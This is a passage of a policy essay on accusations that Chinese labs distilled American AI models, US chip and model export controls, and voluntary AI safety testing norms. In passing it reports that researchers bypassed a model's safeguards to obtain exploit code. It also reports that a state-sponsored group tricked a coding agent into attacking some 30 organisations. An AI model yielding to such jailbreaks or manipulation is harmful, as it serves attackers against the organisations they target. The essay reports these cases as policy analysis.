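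Congress could make the law better suited to distillation by giving AI companies ownership of their models' answers. Sokhansanj warns that this would let the companies control text that nobody there wrote, and would stop others from learning from models trained on everyone's work. Drug companies had patents, which TRIPS obliged Indian and Brazilian courts to enforce. AI companies have no comparable right to enforce in China, or even in the United States.

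### The accusations in numbers

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. In February 2026 it said that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it made a larger accusation against Alibaba, in a letter that Reuters saw. According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in September.

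| Accusation by Anthropic | Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | Over 23 million | Not given |

The Alibaba figures cover 22 April to 5 June, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. They average about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only 26 a day per account. A busy programmer might send that many, so a provider looking at one account at a time would see nothing odd. Anthropic says the laboratories got access through resellers, who spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed.

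Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses and other technical records, and in Moonshot's case matched them to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

OpenAI and the White House have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions, and on 30 September it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). In July Kratsios said that Moonshot had covertly distilled Fable, an advanced Anthropic model, to build its Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). A day earlier, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had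 threatened sanctions.

All the figures in the table come from Anthropic, and SCSP, an American policy group worried about Chinese distillation, warns that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It also supports export controls on chips, and in its February post it used the campaigns to argue for them. But several companies have reported similar behaviour, and the Chinese replies do not explain the traffic.

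The figures also do not show how much the laboratories gained. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges in the February accusation, yet its models were among the best in China. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this and gave engineering, algorithms and data as much credit as distillation. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) favours sanctions but thinks stopping these campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

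### China's reply and the American record

China's government has denied the accusations and called them hypocritical. The foreign ministry called the April memorandum groundless. On 9 September, the day after the joint advisory, the commerce ministry said that developers everywhere, including American companies, use distillation, and that calling it an attack showed "a clear double standard". It promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

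*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder", an older phrase that critics of drug patents could also have applied to Switzerland.

Much of the evidence for the charge comes from Americans. Authors sued Anthropic for downloading about 7 million pirated books as training material. In June 2025, a California court found that fair use, an exception to copyright, might cover training on legally obtained books, but it let the claims about pirated copies go ahead. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, which the authors' lawyers called the largest copyright recovery in history. When Anthropic accused the three Chinese laboratories five months later, Elon Musk wrote, "How dare they steal the stuff Anthropic stole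 from human coders??"

Musk acknowledged in testimony at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that his own company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent. He said that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) adds two American examples. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built the models Alpaca and Vicuna partly from the output of OpenAI's models. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2, which it promoted as its own work until outside developers noticed an internal label referring to Moonshot's model Kimi K2.5. One of Cursor's founders then admitted that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. Cursor later said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base.

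### How similar the acts are

Whether these cases show a double standard depends on how the rule is worded. If the rule forbids training a model on other people's work without permission, American companies have plainly broken it. If it forbids using false identities to get into a service that has shut the user out, most of the American examples are irrelevant.

| Act | Did the owner allow it? | Was there evasion? | What happened to the company |
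|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese laboratories distil Claude | No | Yes, according to Anthropic | Closed accounts and threats of sanctions |
| Anthropic trains on pirated books | No | It used pirate libraries | A $1.5 billion settlement |
| xAI distils OpenAI's models | OpenAI's terms restrict it | None reported | No penalty reported |
| Cursor builds on Kimi K2.5 | Yes, Moonshot released it openly | No, but Cursor did not say so at first | Embarrassment |

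Anthropic's use of books is a good comparison in some ways. Both Anthropic and the Chinese laboratories took material that other people had spent years or large sums of money producing, and used it to make a commercial product. Taking the books was worse in one respect, because authors have a recognised legal right in their books and Anthropic has no such right in Claude's answers. The Chinese laboratories also seem to have paid for at least some of what they took, since shared payment methods were one of the signs that exposed DeepSeek.

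But the authors could sue Anthropic in an American court, and they won a great deal of money. Anthropic has little prospect of doing the same to MiniMax. Just Security makes this point in its first article, and also argues that the Chinese campaigns involved deliberate fraud on a large scale. The distinction is fair but somewhat convenient, because Just Security itself concedes that American laboratories may have broken many websites' terms of service when they collected training data. Small websites rarely have the means to notice such violations, let alone to count the requests and publish the total.

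Anthropic's piracy is a historical double standard if the company has stopped doing it. Training on copyrighted work without a licence is a concurrent double standard, because American developers still do it and defend it in court.

xAI's conduct is the closest match to what the rules forbid, because it trained on a competitor's closed model. It is good evidence of selective enforcement, at least by the government. Kratsios has publicly accused Moonshot, and the bill in Congress is aimed only at foreign actors. The match is not perfect. Musk admitted to distillation of unknown size, and there is no report that xAI used thousands of false accounts. However, an American company that did use them would still fall outside the bill.

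Composer 2 is a weak example of Americans distilling a Chinese model, which is how Fudan University presents it. Cursor started from Kimi's published parameters, which Moonshot had released so that people could build on them, and trained them further. Critics can fairly accuse Cursor of taking too much credit. China's commerce ministry has also said that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. If those models were open-weight, the companies didn't have to bypass any access restrictions.

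American defenders of the rules also answer that national security matters more than consistency. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or attack computer systems. After reviewing more than 80 papers and patents, Reuters found in August that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on the output of American models (AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026)). Just Security concludes that the government has its own reason to act, whatever American companies did with other people's books.

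This is a reasonable answer to an American wondering whether to support sanctions, but it gives a Chinese engineer no reason to obey the rules. It also rests partly on facts nobody has established, and Sokhansanj wants the government to study whether distillation removes safeguards or adds much to dangerous capabilities.

### What happened to compliance

In mid-November 2026 Reuters found that distillation was spreading through Chinese industry. Nine days later it reported that better safeguards were slowing two of China's leading laboratories. Both can be true because the first report is mostly about many small users and the second is about a few very large ones.

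For the first report, Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that the practice had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the material. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used another OpenAI model to translate them, producing 10,750 training examples in two languages for a model made by Alibaba. In 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described a more systematic version, in which OpenAI models generated training material in languages other than Chinese.

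These projects are far smaller than the campaigns Anthropic alleges. A provider would hardly notice 5,000 answers. Some of the projects may not have broken the rules, since OpenAI's terms have exceptions and a university is not obviously a competitor. The documents also cannot show what share of Chinese developers comply, because a company that decides not to distil has no reason to write a paper about it.

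Still, the researchers published their methods under their own names. They would probably have been more discreet if they had thought they were doing something shameful or expected a penalty. The Shanghai researchers did warn that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs, but they did not object that it was unfair to OpenAI.

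The second report concerns Z.AI, which had planned to release a model called GLM-5.5 in November. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times, Z.AI missed that date, and a person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. A person familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards had slowed its work too. A new American rule on overseas computing, in force since 19 November, could delay GLM-5.5 further.

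The account rests on two anonymous people, which is weak evidence, and a laboratory that is running late might want to blame the Americans. But it would be an odd excuse to invent, because it amounts to admitting that the laboratory had been relying on distillation. Z.AI was also still able to release a smaller stopgap model, GLM-5.4, that same week.

When OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to copy, Moonshot switched to distilling models from Google and Meta, according to Constantin, whose account also draws on Reuters. The safeguards therefore produced compliance with two companies' rules, but part of that improvement is only distillation moving to the other two. If Google and Meta also improve their defences, Moonshot may run out of good substitutes.

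Public accusations seem to have done much less. Anthropic named Moonshot in February and put its exchanges at 3.4 million. The White House memorandum came in April, and in September Anthropic put the number at 23 million. The two figures may cover periods of different length, and Anthropic has probably become better at spotting distillers, so they don't show that Moonshot distilled seven times as much. But there is no sign that the accusations shamed Moonshot into stopping.

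### Profit, barriers or belief

The laboratories' behaviour looks much like what an economist would expect from a company that has a cheap shortcut and faces a small penalty for taking it. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) describes this situation in a mathematical model with two companies. An incumbent sells a good AI model at a fixed price. A competitor decides how many of that model's answers to buy as training material, and what to charge for the model it trains on them. Each additional answer improves the competitor's model by less than the last, and it never becomes as good as the original.

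In this model, raising prices does not reliably discourage distillation. When the incumbent charges very little, the competitor has no room to undercut it and has to compete on quality, and a modest price rise leads the competitor to distil more. Above a certain price, further rises lead it to distil less, because it can win customers with a worse product that is much cheaper.

Penalties work better if the provider can detect distillation. Sen and colleagues prove that some finite penalty is always large enough to stop it completely. If distillation is worth $50 million to a laboratory that has a 40 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $125 million. In practice, providers usually penalise distillation by closing the account, which a reseller can replace within hours. Just Security describes the result as a high expected benefit at almost no expected cost.

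Stopping distillation also hurts customers, because the incumbent in the model can charge them more when it has no cheaper rival. Sen and colleagues suggest that a company unable to detect distillation could instead take the competitor's market by releasing its own cheap, distilled version. Users would be better off this way because they would still have a choice.

Profit and technical barriers therefore explain most of what has happened, including the move to Google and Meta. The behaviour shows little sign of resentment of American hypocrisy. Microsoft's security researchers saw people apparently linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI as early as 2024, before Anthropic's settlement and Washington's first accusations. xAI also distilled OpenAI's models, though it had no grievance against the American government.

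Legitimacy still matters, but the rule against distillation may never have had any. If Musk is right that AI companies generally distil one another, few people in the industry think it is wrong, so the charge of hypocrisy had little belief in the rule to weaken. Hurd argues that when people do not believe in a rule, the enforcer has to watch them constantly. Consistent with this, Anthropic now puts its effort into searching for coordinated accounts among millions of ordinary customers.

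The complaint could matter more to governments. China's regulators could stop a Chinese laboratory far more easily than Anthropic can, and American officials raised the subject with them at talks in Chengdu in July. According to an American official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific. In private, Chinese officials accepted that some conduct might be theft and left open whether distillation was, a milder position than the commerce ministry took in public two months later.

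The double standard gives Beijing a respectable reason to refuse to help enforce rules against distillation, but Beijing also has a strong economic reason. Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general, though not specifically of American models, because it makes AI cheaper for the country's factories. Beijing would probably be just as reluctant to help if American laboratories had paid for all the books they used to train their models.

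The charge of hypocrisy has had little visible effect on politicians in Washington. Chow and Levin found that counter-accusations made Americans less willing to support sanctions, but all 43 committee members who voted on the bill supported it, two months after Musk mocked Anthropic. Some American start-ups have defended Chinese models, mainly because they use those models themselves.

There is little sign that the complaint has changed the wording of the rule either. Anthropic's February post already called distillation a legitimate method and objected to doing it through fraudulent accounts. The April memorandum also distinguishes legitimate distillation from the industrial kind, and the bill applies only when access controls are evaded. Fedasiuk likewise wants sanctions to punish the fraud, not the technique. American companies can claim to obey a rule like that much more convincingly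 than a ban on learning from others. The narrower rule also suits them because a broader ban would have applied to their own engineers. The bill would be more even-handed if it also applied to an American company that opened 24,000 false accounts.

A better test of the complaint would be how Chinese laboratories treat one another's closed models. If they also distil these against the owners' terms, resentment of the United States can hardly be the reason. If they don't, even though copying would be just as easy and profitable, the belief that a rule is fair may matter more than the evidence so far suggests.

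## Export controls on chips and AI models

A Chinese laboratory that can no longer distil American models can still train its own, but training takes a lot of computing power, and American companies design the best chips. The US government decides who may buy those chips abroad. For 18 days in June 2026, it also decided who could use two of Anthropic's AI models. Complaints from other governments may have helped to end one set of controls in 2025. Since then, governments that want American chips and investment have mostly accepted the rules, whatever they thought of them.

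### Whose help the controls need

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence, and its licensing rules continue to apply after the first sale. A data centre in Malaysia that resells its chips, or starts using them for a restricted customer, may need an American licence even if it had no part in the original export.

How much foreign help the United States needs depends on what it is trying to stop.

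| Aim | Who has to act | What a foreign government can add |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a sale of new chips | The seller, usually American | Very little |
| Stop smuggling and resale | Dealers and customs officers abroad | Inspections and prosecutions |
| Stop Chinese companies renting chips abroad | Data centre operators | Company records and investigations |
| Stop foreigners using a closed AI model | The developer | Nothing |

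If complaints of unfairness affect compliance, they should do so mostly in the cases in the table's second and third rows. Even there, the United States has strong leverage over anyone who wants more chips, because it can refuse the next shipment. A data centre operator that ignores the rules can keep its existing chips, but they will soon be out of date.

### The three-tier rule of January 2025

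In its last days, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which sorted countries into three groups. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), 18 close allies got preferential access to advanced chips, countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, got almost none, and all others faced a cap on the computing power they could import. The rule also put the parameters of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, open-weight models were exempt.

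Drug companies use tiered pricing to charge poorer countries less. The chip rule instead sorted countries by how much the US government trusted them, and those in lower tiers could buy fewer chips, whatever they were willing to pay.

Several allies in the middle tier objected strongly. Poland and Portugal were in that tier, although both belong to NATO and share a single market with Germany and France, which were in the top tier. It was hard to see what principle separated them. The division also risked leakage between tiers, as with medicines, because goods cross the German–Polish border freely.

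The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, just before most of its requirements took effect. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would hold back American innovation, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS also said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

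This is the best evidence that a fairness complaint changed an American rule on AI, because the enforcer itself repeated the complaint. But American chip companies were also protesting because the cap on foreign buyers limited their sales, and a new president was undoing his predecessor's work. Poland's objection alone would probably not have been enough to get the rule withdrawn. Because middle-tier countries never had to comply, there is also no way to tell whether resentment would have made them comply less.

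BIS promised a simpler replacement but did not produce one for 18 months. In the meantime, companies were unsure which older rules still applied. One of these, from 2023, required a licence for sales to Chinese-owned companies in any country. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that it was still in force, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* explains. FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, infers in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that American companies may have been selling high-end chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad for over a year, but nobody has published a count of these sales.

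### Permission to sell some chips to China

While that rule was in doubt, the United States also began to allow some sales to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a final rule issued in January, made licences possible for chips such as Nvidia's H200, which was powerful but no longer the company's best. The text in the Federal Register (2026) sets several conditions. Sales to China must not take factory capacity away from chips for American customers. The volume of a chip shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume the seller ships to users in the United States. The buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips.

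This gives Malaysia or Thailand a fairly good complaint. Washington lets Nvidia sell a limited number of chips directly to China, yet it tells data centres in Southeast Asia to be careful about renting chips to Chinese customers. An American official could answer that the January permissions cover older chips, require a licence for each sale and put American buyers first. That explains why the rules differ, but an operator in Johor who has just lost a Chinese tenant may still suspect that the difference depends partly on who makes the sale.

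### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

Chinese companies that cannot import the best chips can rent them in other countries' data centres. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to limit this. BIS says in Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out how it works:

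1. A supplier needs a licence, anywhere in the world, if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
2. "Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000, so some 750 of them reach the limit. Companies training leading models use many times more.
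3. Data centres that work together over a network count as one, which stops an operator from splitting a Chinese customer's work among several small sites.
4. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future supplies.
5. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a risk that they will end up in China. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports the sale.

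The rule also formally repealed most of the three-tier system, including the control on model parameters.

The exemption in the last step is the clearest case of selective treatment. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) quotes a Thai industry source who expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to take customers from Thai data centres, which will have to wait for licences and spend more on checking customers' identities. American officials may well find it easier to supervise companies with an American parent, but treating those companies as the easiest to trust also serves American commercial interests.

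The rule could seriously harm Chinese laboratories. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months and expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, people familiar with the matter told Reuters in the Business Times report that also described Z.AI's delay. This worst-case forecast came from anonymous sources a week after the rule took effect. Still, if the operator cuts Moonshot off, the company has no way to contest the decision and has to find other chips.

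### Why Malaysia and Thailand went along

Malaysia had a lot to lose either way. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country attracted RM123.5 billion (around $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. Much of the region's business depends on China. Thailand Business News estimates in *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) that between 32 and 63 per cent of Southeast Asian data centre capacity has Chinese links. The width of that range largely reflects how little is known about the tenants.

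Malaysia's government told companies to comply before the rule took effect. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres should follow the American rules, which would give investors "clear direction". He planned to inform all 117 approved projects once the US government had explained the requirements, according to *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (AsiaOne, 2026). Malaysia was also investigating the local unit of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that American officials suspect of helping to get around the controls. Megaspeed denies this. By 24 November the government was preparing to warn operators about companies on American blacklists, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). The *New York Times* had reported that a company in Johor was running Nvidia chips for Alibaba.

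Johari did hold back on the allegation that tenants had re-exported chips illegally. He said Malaysia had received no evidence of this, and he wanted to see names and shipping documents before acting. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. This could be reluctant cooperation from an official who thinks a rule is unfair, or it could equally be what any careful minister would say about an allegation against a large investor.

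The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, was more open about the bargain. On 1 December he told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States. He refused any condition that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he accepted the first condition because "we have no other choice if we want to advance" the country's chip and electronics industries. This condition is separate from the November rule on data centres and seems to belong to wider negotiations with Washington. On 6 December he told two ministers to meet chip makers and assess the impact, since the restrictions could affect tens of thousands of jobs, according to The Straits Times'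 *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026).

Anwar's position closely follows Malaysia's interests. He concedes where American companies have leverage, as with Google's $15 billion project, and refuses where conceding would drive away Chinese investors. He did not need to accuse the United States of hypocrisy to explain either choice.

Thai officials hardly complained. The head of the investment board, Narit Therdsteerasukdi, said the rule was unlikely to hurt Thailand because Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia faced the same terms and Thailand's main digital investors were American (Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026)). The finance ministry thought chips might take longer to arrive but that the rule would help organise the country's data centres, according to the Thai news site Posttoday (2026).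 The central bank also expected a limited impact (Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026)). Thailand was also waiting for a trade deal with the United States, which gave it a good reason not to criticise the rule.

Narit's first reason is partly about fairness. A rule that applied only to Thailand would have sent investors to Malaysia, and might have angered him much more. But he was comparing Thailand with its competitors, and did not seem to mind that American companies in Thailand got better terms than Thai ones.

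Neither country can threaten to buy copies of Nvidia's chips elsewhere, as Thailand did with HIV drugs. The closest substitutes come from China, and the Thai industry source expects Chinese cloud companies to switch to them. The Business Times reports that other operators are looking for American tenants to replace Chinese ones. This suggests that these operators expect the rule to last.

### Project Glasswing and the June shutdown

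A company set the first limits on who could use the most capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a few dozen organisations so that defenders could repair their systems before attackers had an equally capable model. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes these organisations as trusted cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government. Access was tiered and by invitation, and an organisation that was left out could appeal only to Anthropic.

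On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that called for a voluntary scheme in which developers could show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Compliance Week points out that the order did not authorise compulsory licences. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, was available only to Glasswing partners.

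On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department, which uses such letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for something the published rules do not clearly cover. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of such a letter unprecedented. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model. According to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, that included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

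A report by Amazon researchers prompted the export controls. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was minor. In the company's tests, many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem.

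On 26 June a second letter let a set of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June the department lifted the controls altogether, and both models came back the next day. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic promised in return to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. It had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time.

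Some people suspected a political motive. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Department of War over military use of its models, and according to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the order added weight to the suspicion. If that was the motive, the enforcement was selective. But Anthropic was not the only target. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, although this was a request rather than a legal order like the one Anthropic received.

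### The security case

The United States justifies its export controls by claiming that some buyers are dangerous, whereas with drug patents it claimed that everyone should follow the same rule. This makes the charge of a double standard harder to sustain, provided that the danger is real and the controls reduce it.

There is good evidence that advanced AI models can be dangerous. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked its coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded. They also cite British government tests in which the best public models at first made almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company, but 18 months later completed more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. According to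 Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, American officials suspected that Chinese users of advanced American models might attack American infrastructure.

The argument is strongest for the November rule, because it makes little sense to stop a Chinese company from buying 10,000 chips and then let it rent the same chips in Johor. The January sales to China weaken the argument somewhat, since a government that was sure these chips were dangerous would presumably not license half as many for China as for its own country.

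The justification for the June order is weaker. If Anthropic's tests were right, the order denied foreigners something they could get from a Chinese model. But officials had only just learned of the problem and may have preferred to act before checking. That would justify a short pause, but not treating a British hospital as a greater risk than an American one. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing for the website Lawfare, go further and argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of advanced AI at all.

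### What allies said and did after June

The June order made no exception for allies. President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. His complaint was more about reliability than hypocrisy, and it would have been just as valid if the United States had treated every country the same.

There is no sign that it got the models back sooner. Commerce readmitted American organisations first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still talking to the government about its foreign Glasswing partners. Officials lifted the controls in exchange for promises from Anthropic. The order had never depended on foreign governments' help, so they had none to withhold.

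Foreign customers could still look elsewhere, and several analysts say this is happening. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* claims that European and Asian customers are now turning to less erratic suppliers, including Chinese open-weight models. The Stimson Center says some countries may choose Chinese AI. Neither gives figures for how many customers moved after June, and Chinese models were already popular because they were cheap. Anthropic's and OpenAI's foreign sales before and after the shutdown would be better evidence.

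Most national AI capacity is still only planned. Woodward and Rogoyski think only a handful of countries could train leading models themselves, because the cost rises by a factor of two to three and a half each year and two countries hold about 90 per cent of the computing power. They recommend cheaper safeguards, such as running open-weight models on domestic computers, sharing facilities with neighbouring countries and negotiating guarantees of access.

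Open-weight models offer real protection because Washington cannot turn them off, but they are not yet as capable as the models the June order took away. In a joint British and American test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target program in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a browser component, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. A country also needs many advanced chips to run a model of that size, and may need an American licence to buy them. Beijing could also restrict future releases.

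The history of satellite navigation suggests that countries are slow to leave a supplier they no longer trust. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterward it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Although Europe was a close ally, it built its own system, Galileo. Galileo did not offer its first services until 2016, and European drivers used GPS in the meantime.

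## AI safety norms and the coalitions forming over access

An exporter that breaks American chip controls risks prosecution, but most AI safety norms are voluntary. A developer that ignores them may damage its reputation or prompt a new law, but often faces no other consequences. Complaints of double standards are likely to harm safety norms more than chip controls, because the norms depend on the consent of the companies and governments that follow them. Governments have so far kept signing declarations about AI, but the texts now deal less with danger and more with access.

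### What the norms ask of developers

The best-known norm is that developers let outsiders test powerful models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, before release. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 to run such tests. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work, and Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to give it early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

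Developers are also supposed to report accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it happened while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills. Finally, developers are supposed to limit dangerous capabilities, as Anthropic did when it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

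A government that cares mainly about access has more reason to object to limits on AI capabilities than to testing or accident reporting. Limits deprive people of something, while testing may delay a release and reporting an accident takes nothing away from users. Limits are also the hardest of these norms for open-weight developers to follow, because they cannot recall a model after releasing it.

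### Britain's testers lose access and regain it

In September 2026 Anthropic did not give the British institute its new model, Mythos 5.1. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the institute had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in Britain that only the US government would now review the most advanced models. The US government kept its review framework confidential from Americans too. On 9 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a coalition letter urging President Trump to release it.

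The reason for Anthropic's decision became clearer two weeks later, when *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. When asked to justify the policy, the official began, "Because they're American companies".

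This was unfair to Britain but not quite a double standard, since the United States never claimed that governments should not test models early. It is easier to accuse Anthropic of one, because in July it had called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models worldwide, and six weeks later it was offering a model that the world's best-funded public testing body had not seen. But Anthropic seems to have been doing what its own government wanted, and it had not asked for every country to do the testing.

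On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its early access after all. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) cites a newspaper report that Narayan had lobbied for the change. He credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing politicians and technology executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

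Britain did better than the European governments that complained about the June cut-off, probably because it could offer testers who are good at finding problems that American companies and officials also want to know about. There is little sign that anyone in Washington changed policy out of embarrassment.

### American commitments without regulation

The US government has encouraged safety measures while opposing most laws that would require them. At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios argued for rejecting global governance in favour of national "AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The June executive order on advanced AI relied on voluntary testing and set up a voluntary clearinghouse where companies and agencies would find and fix software flaws. In its report on the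 order, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) also quoted David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI. A week earlier, Sacks had called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America".

On 29 September, five days after Politico revealed the request about British testers, six companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that this accord is also voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

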